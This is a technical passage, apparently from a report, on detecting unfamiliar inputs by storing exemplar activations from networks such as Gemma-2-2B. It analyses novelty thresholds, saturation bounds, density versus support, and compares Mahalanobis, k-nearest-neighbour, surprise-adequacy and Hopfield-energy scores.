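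Using the same percentile for every layer does not make distances comparable across layers. The same distance could be routine in one layer and very unusual in another, so a monitor that covers several layers needs a measurement of the normal distances in each. This is a reason to set the alarm level, the score above which a monitor flags an input, separately from the novelty threshold.

The threshold a percentile gives also depends on the calibration sample. Activations from a narrow set of texts tend to lie closer together than activations from the Pile, so the same percentile gives a smaller threshold. This makes a library described as "10th percentile" hard to interpret without knowing where the sample came from.

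### What a coarse library merges

Changing the threshold can change which property a library groups its inputs by. Rumbelow demonstrated this with 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red". Each prompt had a number from 0 to 99, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. The colours were red, blue and yellow, and each of the six ordered pairs had 50 prompts. She took the activation at the last token from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and calibrated the thresholds on these prompts alone.

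She compared the resulting regions with the colours using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings match exactly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Percentile | Regions | Agreement with colour pair | Agreement with final colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

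With the novelty threshold at the 40th percentile, the three regions matched the final colours exactly, and the colour in brackets made no difference. At the 18th, the seven regions matched the six colour pairs almost perfectly. At the 10th, the program broke the pairs into 29 smaller regions, and agreement with both groupings fell. A finer library is therefore not always better at isolating a property a person has in mind.

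In Rumbelow's explanation, an activation is a weighted sum of features, each with its own direction. Two activations are close if they share the features with the largest weights. For example, suppose the directions for three colours are at right angles to each other, and each prompt gives its final colour a weight of 3 and the colour in brackets a weight of 1. The prompts "(blue) red" and "(yellow) red" then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. Prompts with different final colours are at least 53 degrees apart. A threshold of 40 degrees therefore gives three regions, one for each final colour, and a threshold of 20 degrees gives six, one for each combination of bracketed and final colour.

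The threshold can determine whether a monitor flags a new combination of familiar features. Suppose the reference data for this toy model includes every pair except "(yellow) red", which is 26 degrees from "(blue) red". A library with a threshold of 40 degrees would accept "(yellow) red" as familiar, but one with a threshold of 20 degrees would count it as novel.

A feature that always has a small weight may never get a region of its own. In a second experiment, with 200 prompts, yellow appeared in brackets but never as the final colour. The coarse library had one region for red and one for blue. The finer library split each region in two according to the colour in brackets, but neither library had a region for yellow in general. Splitting regions this way also makes libraries grow quickly. If activations vary by ten colours, two languages and three grammatical roles, a library that distinguishes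 every combination needs 60 regions for only 15 features.

Recording only the nearest exemplar loses some information that the distances to the others would keep. In the three-colour experiment with three regions, the nearest region always matched the final colour, the second-nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the farthest matched the missing colour. A program that records only the nearest region would treat "(blue) red" and "(yellow) red" as the same, while one that records all three distances could tell them apart.

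### Library sizes for mathematics, code and chat

The program adds exemplars only when it needs them, so the library's final size gives some indication of how varied the data is at a given threshold. Rumbelow compared school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP) and conversations with an AI assistant (HH-RLHF). She built a library for each at three layers of Gemma-2-2B, using the 8th percentile of distances in the Pile as the threshold for each layer, and every library reached saturation.

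| Layer | Mathematics | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 44 | 58 |
| 12 | 62 | 42 | 73 |
| 20 | 54 | 42 | 89 |

Chat needed the most exemplars at every layer and code the fewest. The ratio of chat to code exemplars grew from 1.3 at layer 4 to 2.1 at layer 20. Later layers may distinguish more kinds of conversation, but not more kinds of code. With the same percentile, the Pile needed 325 exemplars at layer 12, more than four times as many as chat. The sizes don't measure how much the libraries overlap, so they can't be used to determine whether chat would be unfamiliar relative to a library built from code.

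The builds also read different amounts of data, since each stopped at its first empty batch. For chat, the program read 26,897 activations at layer 4 and 80,144 at layer 20. Some of the growth from 58 to 89 exemplars could therefore come from reading three times as much text. Code allows a cleaner comparison between layers 12 and 20, because the program read 40,586 activations and stored 42 exemplars at each layer.

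An earlier run suggests that some of the builds stopped too soon. At layer 12, with the coarser 10th-percentile threshold and a limit of 200,000 activations, Rumbelow's program stored 72 exemplars for chat, 57 for mathematics and 30 for code. Only the code library had saturated by that limit. A finer threshold should normally require more exemplars and more data, yet the 8th-percentile chat build stopped at 73 exemplars after 46,804 activations, probably because one batch happened to contain nothing new.

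### How much an empty batch proves

For libraries built from the Pile, saturation means that 16,384 activations in a row added no exemplar. If each activation independently had a probability *q* of being novel, the probability of none of them being novel would be (1 − *q*)^16,384. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.018%, so saturation seems to rule out, with 95% confidence, a novelty rate above about 0.02%.

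However, the activations are not independent, because they come from 128 passages of 128 tokens each, and the tokens in a passage usually share a language, subject and style. Suppose 2% of passages are in Finnish, the library contains no Finnish, and every activation from a Finnish passage would be novel. A batch of 128 passages has a 7.5% chance of containing no Finnish, in which case the build stops. Then 2% of activations from future text would be novel, about 100 times the supposed limit.

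Counting passages instead of activations gives a more cautious bound. If *q* is the probability that a passage contains at least one novel activation, the probability of an empty batch is (1 − *q*)^128, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 2.3%. An empty batch therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about one passage in 43 contains a novel activation. At that limit, the rate per token is still about 0.02% if each such passage has only one novel token, but it could be as high as 2.3% if the novel tokens are concentrated in passages like the Finnish ones.

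Even the 2.3% bound assumes that someone chose the batch in advance. Rumbelow's program checks every batch and stops at the first empty one, so it has many chances to stop by luck. If a library is still gaining an average of five exemplars per batch, and they arrive independently, the chance that a particular batch is empty is only 0.7%, but the chance that at least one of the next 100 is empty is about 49%. Empty batches are even more likely if novel activations arrive in clumps. This matters especially for fine libraries, which take many batches to build.

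Rumbelow says that saturation does not guarantee that future inputs will add no exemplars. She has not measured how library sizes change when the program stops only after several batches that add none. Batch size also matters, because the mathematics, code and chat texts are often shorter than 128 tokens, so their batches contain fewer activations and are more likely to add no exemplars.

The counts stored with the exemplars give another estimate, based on the whole build. *Good–Turing estimation* estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not seen before. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) explains that this estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. For a library, it is the number of exemplars that no other activation joined divided by the number of activations processed. If 500 of the 20,295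 exemplars had no other members after 15.1 million activations, the estimate would be about 0.003%.

Related tokens cause the same problem for this estimate, and the remedy is again to count passages. The program would count the passages containing an exemplar that no activation from another passage joined, then divide by the total number of passages. If the 500 exemplars came from 500 different passages out of about 118,000, the estimate would be about 0.4% of passages. It would still be approximate, because the exemplars define the regions and processing the data in a different order would produce different exemplars. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* warns that a stopping rule based on this estimate alone can halt too early, because the estimate varies a lot in small samples.

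A low overall novelty rate can also hide gaps in the library. Ecologists have a similar problem when they sample animals and want to know whether they have found every reasonably common species. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) simulated this problem and counted a species as relevant if it made up at least 0.5% of the population. One rule it tested stops sampling once the species already found make up a large enough estimated share of all individuals. When rare species made up little of the population, this rule tended to stop very early and nearly always missed at least one relevant species. In one such simulation, it missed around 10% of the relevant species.

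Bad data can cause the opposite failure. In the same paper, the ecological rule never stops if identification errors keep producing apparent new species at a high enough rate. Garbled text could likewise add a few meaningless exemplars to a library in every batch, so the build would never saturate, even after the program had covered all the ordinary text.

Testing the finished library on new passages avoids the bias from stopping when a batch happens to contain few novel activations. An engineer stops adding exemplars, runs the network on a fixed number of passages not used to build the library, and counts how many contain an activation beyond the threshold. If 3,000 independently chosen passages contain none, the 95% upper bound on the share of passages with such an activation falls from 2.3% to 0.1%. The bound applies only to text from the same source as those passages.

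## Whether the library records range or density

A library could record where a network's normal activations occur, how often they occur there, and what each one was. The support of the distribution is the set of places where activations can occur, and its density is how closely they are packed in each place. The exemplars alone approximate the support, and the stored counts add a rough estimate of the density. The program discarded nearly all of the individual activations.

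### Two clusters of the same width

Suppose each activation is a single number. The reference data contain 900 activations spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 100 spread evenly from 10 to 11. With a novelty threshold of 0.1, the program stores between 6 and 10 exemplars for each cluster, typically about 8 if the activations arrive in random order. The first cluster has nine times as many activations, but the extra ones fall within 0.1 of existing exemplars, so you can't tell from the exemplars alone which cluster was more common.

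The library records range rather than density only if the threshold is large enough for the exemplars to cover both clusters. With a threshold of 0.0001, every activation becomes an exemplar, so the library holds 900 from one cluster and 100 from the other. A library with a very small threshold therefore partly reflects density, because its exemplars don't yet cover the support.

Other ways of choosing representatives favour common activations. The k-means method picks a fixed number of centres to minimise the average squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre. With 16 centres, the best arrangement here puts 11 in the common cluster and 5 in the rare one. Leader clustering represents both clusters in about the same detail, which suits a monitor that must recognise rare but normal inputs.

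We can recover the frequencies from the stored counts, which add up to 900 in one cluster and 100 in the other. The counts also let us detect a change that we couldn't see in any single activation. If 40 of 100 new, independently sampled activations fall between 10 and 11, each one is familiar, but based on the reference data we would expect only about 10 of them in that range, give or take 3.

The number of activations in a region depends on the region's size as well as its density. In the common cluster, a region 0.2 wide holds about 180 activations and a region 0.1 wide holds about 90, although the density is the same in both. Dividing the count by the region's size would correct for this, but measuring volume in thousands of dimensions is impractical.

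A program can also record how often activation values occur without keeping the individual activations. In *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Akumu, Cintas and colleagues stored a histogram for each neuron that counts the reference activations in each range of values. For 1,000 neurons of a network that generates art, this took 484 megabytes, compared with 669 for the method that keeps the raw values. Detection was about as good with either method.

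Keeping a separate histogram for each neuron loses information about which values occur together. If half the reference activations are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), both histograms show 0 and 1 as equally common. The activation (0, 1) then looks normal in each neuron, although it never occurred. If the library instead stored (0, 0) and (1, 1) as exemplars, (0, 1) would be at a distance of 1 from both.

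### Covering the support with balls

In a 1980 paper on detecting abnormal behaviour, Luc Devroye and Gary Wise proposed estimating a support by drawing a ball of the same radius around every observation and taking the union of the balls. *Set estimation* (Cuevas, 2009) gives the condition for this estimate to converge on the true support. As the number of observations *n* grows, the radius ε must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that *n*ε^*d* keeps growing, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The number of observations in a ball is roughly proportional to *n*ε^*d*, so each ball must gain observations even as it shrinks.

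A monitor that accepts every activation within its alarm level of an exemplar uses nearly the same estimate as Devroye and Wise, but with balls around the exemplars only. If the alarm level is *a*, these balls lie inside the set that Devroye and Wise's method gives with radius *a*. Every reference activation is within the novelty threshold *r* of an exemplar, so enlarging the exemplars' balls to radius *a* + *r* covers that whole set.

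However, the library's balls don't shrink as the data grow, so the estimate never converges on the support. Suppose the common cluster had an empty gap from 0.5 to 0.6. With plenty of data, every point in the gap would be within about 0.05 of a reference activation, and so within about 0.15 of an exemplar. A monitor with an alarm level of 0.2 would accept the whole gap, no matter how much data it had.

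Smaller balls reveal gaps but also leave false holes where the data happen to be sparse. Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, quote a rule for how large the radius should be:

ε > [2 ln *n* / (*n* δ ω)]^(1/*d*),

where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The constant δ describes the thinnest parts of the distribution: every small ball centred in the support must have a probability of at least δ times its volume. For a million observations spread evenly along a line of length 1, δ is 1/2, because half of a ball at either end lies outside the line. The rule gives a radius of about 0.00003. For a million observations spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, δ is 1/1,024, because only that fraction of a ball at a corner lies inside the cube. The radius is then about 0.64, so a single ball is wider than the cube.

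For real activations, δ is unknown. Cholaquidis and colleagues show how to estimate it if the distribution has such a constant, but they prove that whether it has one cannot be determined from any finite sample. In high dimensions, adding data reduces the error slowly. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels, 2019) quotes a result that, under suitable conditions, the error of the union of balls shrinks in proportion to (log *n* / *n*)^(1/*d*). Halving the error in ten dimensions therefore takes more than 1,000 times as much data.

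Estimating the support may also be the wrong goal, because it gives an exemplar from one corrupted file the same weight as an exemplar with 10,000 members. Cuevas points out that large parts of a support can be almost empty, and describes an alternative that keeps only the regions where the density exceeds a cut-off. Dropping exemplars with few members is a crude version of this, but it also removes some inputs that are rare but normal.

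### How far the weighted library is from the data

A library with counts is a simplified copy of the reference data in which every activation has moved to an exemplar. The Wasserstein distance measures how much the copy differs from the original. If the two distributions were piles of sand of equal weight, it would be the smallest average distance the grains could travel to reshape one pile into the other.

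The storage rule puts a limit on this distance. Give each of the *N* reference activations a weight of 1/*N*, and give each exemplar its count divided by *N*. One plan is to move every activation to the exemplar it joined. No activation moves farther than *r*, so the average distance is at most *r*, and the cheapest plan can't cost more than this one:

*W*(data, library) ≤ average distance moved ≤ *r*.

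The proof depends on the counts. In the example with two clusters, the weighted library is within 0.1 of the data. If the library instead has 8 equally weighted exemplars in each cluster, each cluster gets half the weight, although one contains 90% of the data. Matching the library would then require moving 40% of the data about 10 units, so the distance is about 4, even though the exemplars cover the support equally well in both cases.

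Canas and Rosasco (2012) proved a sharper result in *Learning Probability Measures with respect to Optimal Transport Metrics*. Weighting each exemplar by the share of activations nearest to it brings the library as close to the data as any weights on those exemplars can. The Wasserstein distance between the library and the data is then exactly the average distance from an activation to its nearest exemplar. The program's counts may differ slightly from the best weights because it doesn't reassign activations to exemplars added later, but a second pass through the data would correct them.

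The limit *r* is not very informative when the threshold is large, as in Rumbelow's layer-20 library of 5,796 exemplars, where *r* is 1.25. The average cosine distances that her program stores for each region give a tighter limit. If the average over all activations were 0.6, for example, the Wasserstein distance, measured in straight-line distance, would be at most √(2 × 0.6), or about 1.10.

### Why the bound stops at the data

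By the triangle inequality, the library's distance from the true distribution is at most *r* plus the distance between the true distribution and the reference data. The storage rule limits only *r*, while the other term depends on how well the reference data represent their source.

Canas and Rosasco proved that this second part can't shrink quickly. If a distribution spreads smoothly over a *d*-dimensional surface, its distance from a sample of *n* points shrinks no faster than *n*^(−1/*d*). With ten dimensions, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many points. The same limit applies to a library with *K* exemplars, whatever their weights, because the proof depends only on the number of points. Processing more text without storing more exemplars therefore can't bring the library arbitrarily close to the true distribution.

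Even a small Wasserstein distance would not guarantee that the library covers rare inputs, because the distance is an average. In the earlier example, 2% of passages are in Finnish and the library contains none. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the missing Finnish adds at most 0.04 to the distance. That is tiny compared with a threshold of 1.25, yet every Finnish activation would count as novel and cause a false alarm.

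### One Gaussian per class

A common alternative to a library is to summarise each class by its mean and the way its activations spread around it. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the usual formula, which scores an activation *x* by

min over classes *c* of (*x* − μ_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ_*c*).

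Here μ_*c* is the mean of class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This distance measures a deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. If a class has its mean at the origin and a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, the points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3.

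All the classes usually share one covariance matrix because there are often too few examples to estimate a separate one for each, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. For activations with 2,304 numbers, the shared matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries and takes up about as much space as 1,150 exemplars.

The method assumes that each class forms one Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that real image features violate these assumptions. The feature vectors varied in length, which was one strong sign of this and made detection worse.

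The assumption can fail badly if a class's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the program does not rescale them. Their mean is the centre of the circle, and their variance is 1/2 in every direction. Each activation therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of √2, about 1.41, while the centre has a distance of 0. Under the Gaussian, the empty centre is more typical than any of the real data, so any alarm level that accepts the ring also accepts the centre.

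A library with a novelty threshold of 0.5 would have exemplars only on the ring. The centre is 1 away from every exemplar, while each reference activation is within 0.5 of an exemplar, so an alarm level of 0.7 would flag the centre but none of the reference activations. Similarly, if a class consists of two groups, such as sevens with and without a bar, its mean can fall in the gap between them.

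The Gaussian's tendency to fill empty space helps when the data are sparse and the class forms a single cloud. Suppose the reference activations are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a new one is 5. A library with an alarm level of 0.5 flags it, because the nearest exemplar is 1 away. A Gaussian fitted to the same data has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.8, so it scores 5 as ordinary. A library needs reference data near every normal input, while a Gaussian needs only enough data to estimate its mean and covariance.

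The Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of the data's covariance, which can take many examples when there are many dimensions. For example, three points in three-dimensional space always lie on a plane, so the estimated spread perpendicular to that plane is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2022) found the Mahalanobis distance unreliable compared with other scores when only 4,000 training images were available. It says the covariance is especially hard to estimate when there are about as many examples as dimensions, or fewer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) notes that inverting the covariance matrix can be numerically unstable, whereas nearest-neighbour distances need no inverse and make no assumption about the shape of the data.

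Statisticians can correct a poor covariance estimate by blending it with a simpler one, such as equal spread in every direction. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested such corrections for detecting user requests outside a system's known categories. With five examples per category, the corrected estimates beat the plain one on all four datasets. On one dataset with 1,500 examples, about twice the 768 dimensions, the plain estimate became competitive. The corrected estimates also beat the other detection methods on three of the four datasets. A Gaussian can therefore be a good choice with little data if its covariance is corrected and the classes are roughly cloud-shaped.

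### Averaged cells in an activation atlas

An activation atlas is a visual map of a network's activations. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues built one for InceptionV1, an image classifier, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They ran a million training images through the network and recorded the activation for one random patch of each. They then used a program called UMAP to arrange these activations in two dimensions, with similar ones near each other. They laid a grid over the result, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture to represent each average. Areas of the map showed fur, water, text and fruit.

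Some versions of the atlas draw cells larger when they contain more activations, so they show density as well as support, like a library with counts. But the cells are squares on a flattened map, and two activations in the same cell can be far apart in the original space. No fixed threshold limits how far an activation lies from its cell's average, so the Wasserstein bound doesn't apply.

Like running means, the pictures also rely on averages, which may not resemble anything the network produces. Carter and colleagues warn that averaging can hide important features if the grid size is poorly chosen. They also tried k-means and other clustering methods, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret. They wanted a readable map and often found 100,000 activations enough for that, but a novelty detector has to handle the activations that such a sample misses.

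### What the region number preserves

Rumbelow tested how much useful information remains when a program keeps only the number of each activation's region. The experiment used libraries from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and a standard set of tests called SAEBench. These tests train simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to recognise properties of a text such as its topic, its sentiment or the programming language it contains. One probe received only the share of the text's tokens that fell in each region, and the other received the average of the text's full activations.

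| Regions | Maximum bits per token | Accuracy relative to the full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | 7.7 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 10.2 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 12.3 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 14.3 | 90.5% |

The region number takes at most 14.3 bits in the largest library, whereas the original activation has 2,304 numbers. The probe didn't receive the exemplars' positions either, so everything it learned came from how often each region occurred.

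The percentages overstate how well the region numbers do, because a probe that guesses also gets some answers right. With 203 regions, accuracy was 0.786, compared with 0.959 for the full probe. If guessing would give 0.5, the region numbers provided about 62% of the full probe's improvement over guessing. The same calculation gives about 80% for the largest library.

Reconstructing the activations is harder than recognising topics. With 203 regions, Rumbelow's reconstructions explained 49.6% of the variance using exemplars and 53.1% using region means, where 100% is a perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than using the overall average for every activation. These reconstructions also kept each activation's length along the exemplar or mean direction, which gave them an advantage over using the region number alone. Replacing that length with a fixed value for each region could only increase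 the error.

Together, the region and the extra number therefore miss about half the variation in this small library. The probe results don't show whether the missed variation matters for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A monitor can recover a little of what the region number loses by also measuring an activation's distance from the exemplar, but two activations at the same distance can still lie on opposite sides of the exemplar.

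## Novelty scores and their results

The simplest novelty score is the distance to the nearest exemplar. But that exemplar could be a fluke, so other scores also use its neighbours, its class, or everything in the library.

### Five scores for the same inputs

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, and a monitor has stored seven activations, all rescaled to length 1 so that they lie on a circle. The class A activations are at 0, 10, 20 and 60 degrees, and the class B activations are at 120, 130 and 140 degrees. Three new activations arrive at 30, 70 and 230 degrees. The network assigns the first two to class A and the third to class B.

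The activations at 30 and 70 degrees are each 10 degrees from the nearest stored activation, a straight-line distance of 0.17. They have the same nearest-distance score, although the first is next to a group of three stored activations and the second is next to a single one that might come from a corrupted file. The activation at 230 degrees is 90 degrees from the nearest stored activation, a distance of 1.41.

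The *k*-th nearest distance is the distance from an input's activation to the *k*-th closest stored activation. With *k* = 3, the scores are 0.52, 0.85 and 1.64. One stray stored activation can no longer make an input look familiar, because the score is low only when at least three stored activations are nearby.

Surprise adequacy comes from software testing, where Kim and colleagues proposed it in 2018 to measure how much test inputs differ from the training data. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, describe two forms. The density form places a bell curve of width *h* on each stored activation and averages the heights of these curves at the new activation. Apart from a constant, the score is

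−log[(1/*N*) Σ exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2*h*²)],

where *d*ᵢ is the distance to the *i*-th of the *N* stored activations. For the activation at 30 degrees with *h* = 0.25, the four curves from class A have heights of 0.78, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.12, and class B adds almost nothing. The average over all seven is 0.20, so the score is 1.61.

The ratio form works only for classifiers. It finds the nearest stored activation that the network assigns to the same class as the new input, then divides the new input's distance from that activation by that activation's distance from the nearest one in any other class. The activation at 30 degrees is 0.17 from the one at 20 degrees, which is 1.53 from class B, so the ratio is 0.11. The activation at 70 degrees scores 0.17. If the network had assigned it to class B, its nearest match would be at 120 degrees and the ratio would be 0.85, so the ratio is partly a check on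 the network's answer.

The last score comes from Hopfield networks, models of memory that store patterns and recall the one most like a given cue. Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define the energy of an activation *x* as

*E*(*x*) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β *x*·*x*ᵢ) + ½|*x*|² + constant,

where *x*·*x*ᵢ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the new and stored activations. High energy means that *x* is unlike the stored patterns.

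For vectors of length 1, *x*·*x*ᵢ equals 1 − *d*ᵢ²/2. Substituting this into the energy gives the density form of surprise with a curve width of 1/√β, divided by β. With that width, the two scores rank inputs identically. With β = 16, which matches *h* = 0.25, the energies are 0.10, 0.14 and 1.12.

| Score | 30° | 70° | 230° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.41 |
| Third-nearest distance | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.64 |
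| Surprise, density form | 1.61 | 2.18 | 17.88 |
| Surprise, ratio form | 0.11 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Hopfield energy | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.12 |

β controls how many stored activations noticeably affect the energy. When β is very large, the closest one dominates, and the energy approaches half the squared distance to it. When β is close to zero, every stored activation counts almost equally, and the energy depends only on how well the input matches their average. That average points to about 67 degrees, so the activation at 70 degrees would get the lowest score of the three, although it has only one close neighbour. A single Gaussian has the same problem with data that form a ring, because it scores the empty middle as typical.

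### Distance to the k-th neighbour

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Yiyou Sun and colleagues tested the *k*-th nearest distance on image classifiers. For every training image, they stored the activation from the layer just before the output, rescaled to length 1. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they set *k* to 50 and used unfamiliar images of house numbers, textures and various scenes. On ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they set *k* to 1,000 and used images of plants and animals, scenes and textures from categories outside the training set.

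The table gives averages over the unfamiliar collections. Its energy score combines the network's class scores before the softmax discards their overall level, and is different from Hopfield energy. Contrastive training teaches a network to give images of the same class similar activations and images of different classes dissimilar ones.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
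|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 57.7% | 0.909 | 67.0% | 0.820 |
| Ordinary, energy score | 38.0% | 0.931 | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 0.865 | 87.4% | 0.555 |
| Ordinary, *k*-th neighbour | 29.2% | 0.946 | 54.7% | 0.844 |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 16.5% | 0.972 | 63.2% | 0.801 |
| Contrastive, *k*-th neighbour | 11.1% | 0.979 | 38.5% | 0.909 |

These were strong results in 2022, and the neighbour score beat the Mahalanobis distance in every pairing. But with ordinary training on ImageNet, its lead over the energy score in average FPR95 came entirely from the texture images. The neighbour score accepted 10.9% of these and the energy score accepted 53.7%. On the other three collections, the energy score accepted fewer unfamiliar images, about 60% on average compared with 69% for the neighbour score. The energy score also had the higher average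 AUROC. Anyone whose unfamiliar inputs look more like scenes than textures would have reason to prefer the energy score.

The network's training mattered as much as the choice of score. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training cut the neighbour score's FPR95 from 29.2% to 11.1%. Unfamiliar images that resembled the training data remained hard to detect even with contrastive training. The FPR95 was 38.8% for images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 other classes.

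Without rescaling the activations, the FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher, and the monitor accepted nearly all of the unfamiliar images. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images tend to produce longer activations, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two familiar activations of length 20 that differ by 20 degrees are 6.9 apart, while an unfamiliar activation of length 4 and a familiar one of length 5 that differ by 60 degrees are only 4.6 apart. After rescaling to length 1, these distances become 0.35 and 1, so the unfamiliar activation is correctly measured as farther away.

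There is also a theoretical argument for the score. If *r* is the distance to the *k*-th nearest of *n* stored activations, each with *m* numbers, the density at that point is roughly

*k* / (*n* *c* *r*^(*m*−1)),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent is *m* − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. A limit on the distance is thus a limit on the estimated density. Sun and colleagues prove that this gives the same decisions as the optimal rule applied to the estimated density, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions. Real unfamiliar inputs don't spread out so evenly, as the difference between textures and scenes shows.

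### Neighbours in a thinned-out library

The *k*-th neighbour score must be changed to work with a library of exemplars, because the storage rule removes the close neighbours that the score counts. With a novelty threshold of 15 degrees, the seven activations above reduce to exemplars at 0, 20, 60, 120 and 140 degrees. An activation at 10 degrees, in the middle of class A, is 0.17 from its third-nearest stored activation in the full data, but 0.85 from its third-nearest exemplar in the library, the one at 60 degrees. The activation at 70 degrees also scores 0.85, so the monitor can no longer distinguish an ordinary input from one next to a stray.

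The counts fix this because a program can treat the exemplar at 0 degrees, which represents two activations, as two neighbours. The third neighbour of the activation at 10 degrees is then the exemplar at 20 degrees, and the score returns to 0.17. The Hopfield sum needs the same correction, which multiplies each exemplar's term by its count.

### Surprise adequacy after retraining

Weiss and colleagues re-examined both forms of surprise adequacy by training the same small network on MNIST digits 100 times, with different random starting weights. Their unfamiliar inputs were MNIST test digits with either adversarial changes or realistic corruptions, such as altered contrast or added marks. The digits were still recognisable, so the experiment tested detection of covariate shift and tampering and did not cover new kinds of object.

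| Alteration | Form | Mean AUROC | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Ratio | 0.971 | 0.023 |
| Adversarial | Density | 0.924 | 0.081 |
| Corrupted | Ratio | 0.835 | 0.014 |
| Corrupted | Density | 0.779 | 0.037 |

The ratio form did better on both kinds of alteration and varied less from one network to the next. For the density form, the AUROC on adversarial digits ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 from randomness in training alone. When two scores differ by only a few hundredths, comparing them on a single trained network could easily rank them wrongly. The width of the bell curves affected both the average AUROC and its spread.

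The choice of layer can matter even more. Weiss and colleagues cite an example from the original work in which the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.99 and another layer of the same network gave 0.82. An engineer who tries several layers and reports the best one on the test data will overstate how well the monitor works.

Inefficient code accounted for much of the time needed to compare each input with every stored activation. Rewriting the code for the ratio score cut the time to process the 10,000 MNIST test images on a desktop computer from 2 minutes and 12 seconds to 4 seconds, with the same results.

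### Hopfield energy with and without outliers

Hofmann and colleagues tested Hopfield energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outliers. An earlier version of the score, by Zhang and colleagues, had an average FPR95 of 30.8% and an AUROC of 0.924. Their own version, which combined the activations of two layers, reached 28.2% and 0.939. They chose those two layers because the combination worked best on average, so the improvement may be partly due to the search. Both FPR95 values are close to the *k*-th neighbour score's 29.2% with ordinary training, as expected, since both kinds of score estimate density. However, the networks and unfamiliar collections were not quite the same.

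Hofmann and colleagues' main method has a much lower FPR95, 0.92%. It trains the network to separate CIFAR-10 from a large collection of other images, keeps a second memory of these outliers, and subtracts an input's similarity to the outliers from its similarity to normal patterns. Most of the improvement comes from the training. Adding an outlier memory to a network with ordinary training gave an FPR95 of 19.9%, while training a network on outliers by a simpler method and comparing inputs only with normal patterns gave 2.7%.

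A network that has learned to recognise one collection of outliers may still miss others. The same method accepted 40.8% of the images in a collection of simple geometric shapes, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so the 0.92% is a poor guide to how the monitor would handle unanticipated inputs.

### Choosing which activations to keep

Storing every activation is often feasible. Hofmann and colleagues compared each image with 100,000 stored patterns, which added 7.5% to the running time of a small network and 2% to that of a larger one. But a language model produces an activation for every token, and a monitor on a small device may have little memory, so it is useful to know how small the library can be.

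The simplest method is to keep a random subset of the activations. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of those from ImageNet, about ten per class, and reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10. The FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2% with contrastive training, and fell from 54.7% to 54.3% with ordinary training. These small changes make sense because dividing both *k* and the number of stored activations, *n*, by 100 leaves the density estimate about the same, though noisier.

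A random subset can omit rare inputs with little effect on these averages. If 50 of the million training images show some unusual but normal scene, a 1% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Similar scenes might then set off false alarms, but the FPR95 would hardly change because they make up such a small share of the test images.

Greedy core-set selection is designed to keep such inputs. It starts with one activation, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen until it has a preset number. If it keeps three of the seven activations in the example, it includes the isolated one at 60 degrees wherever it starts. A random choice of three misses that activation four times out of seven.

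Greedy selection is closely related to the library's storage rule, but it fixes the library's size instead of the distance that each exemplar covers. It also needs all the activations before it starts, whereas the storage rule can discard them as it goes.

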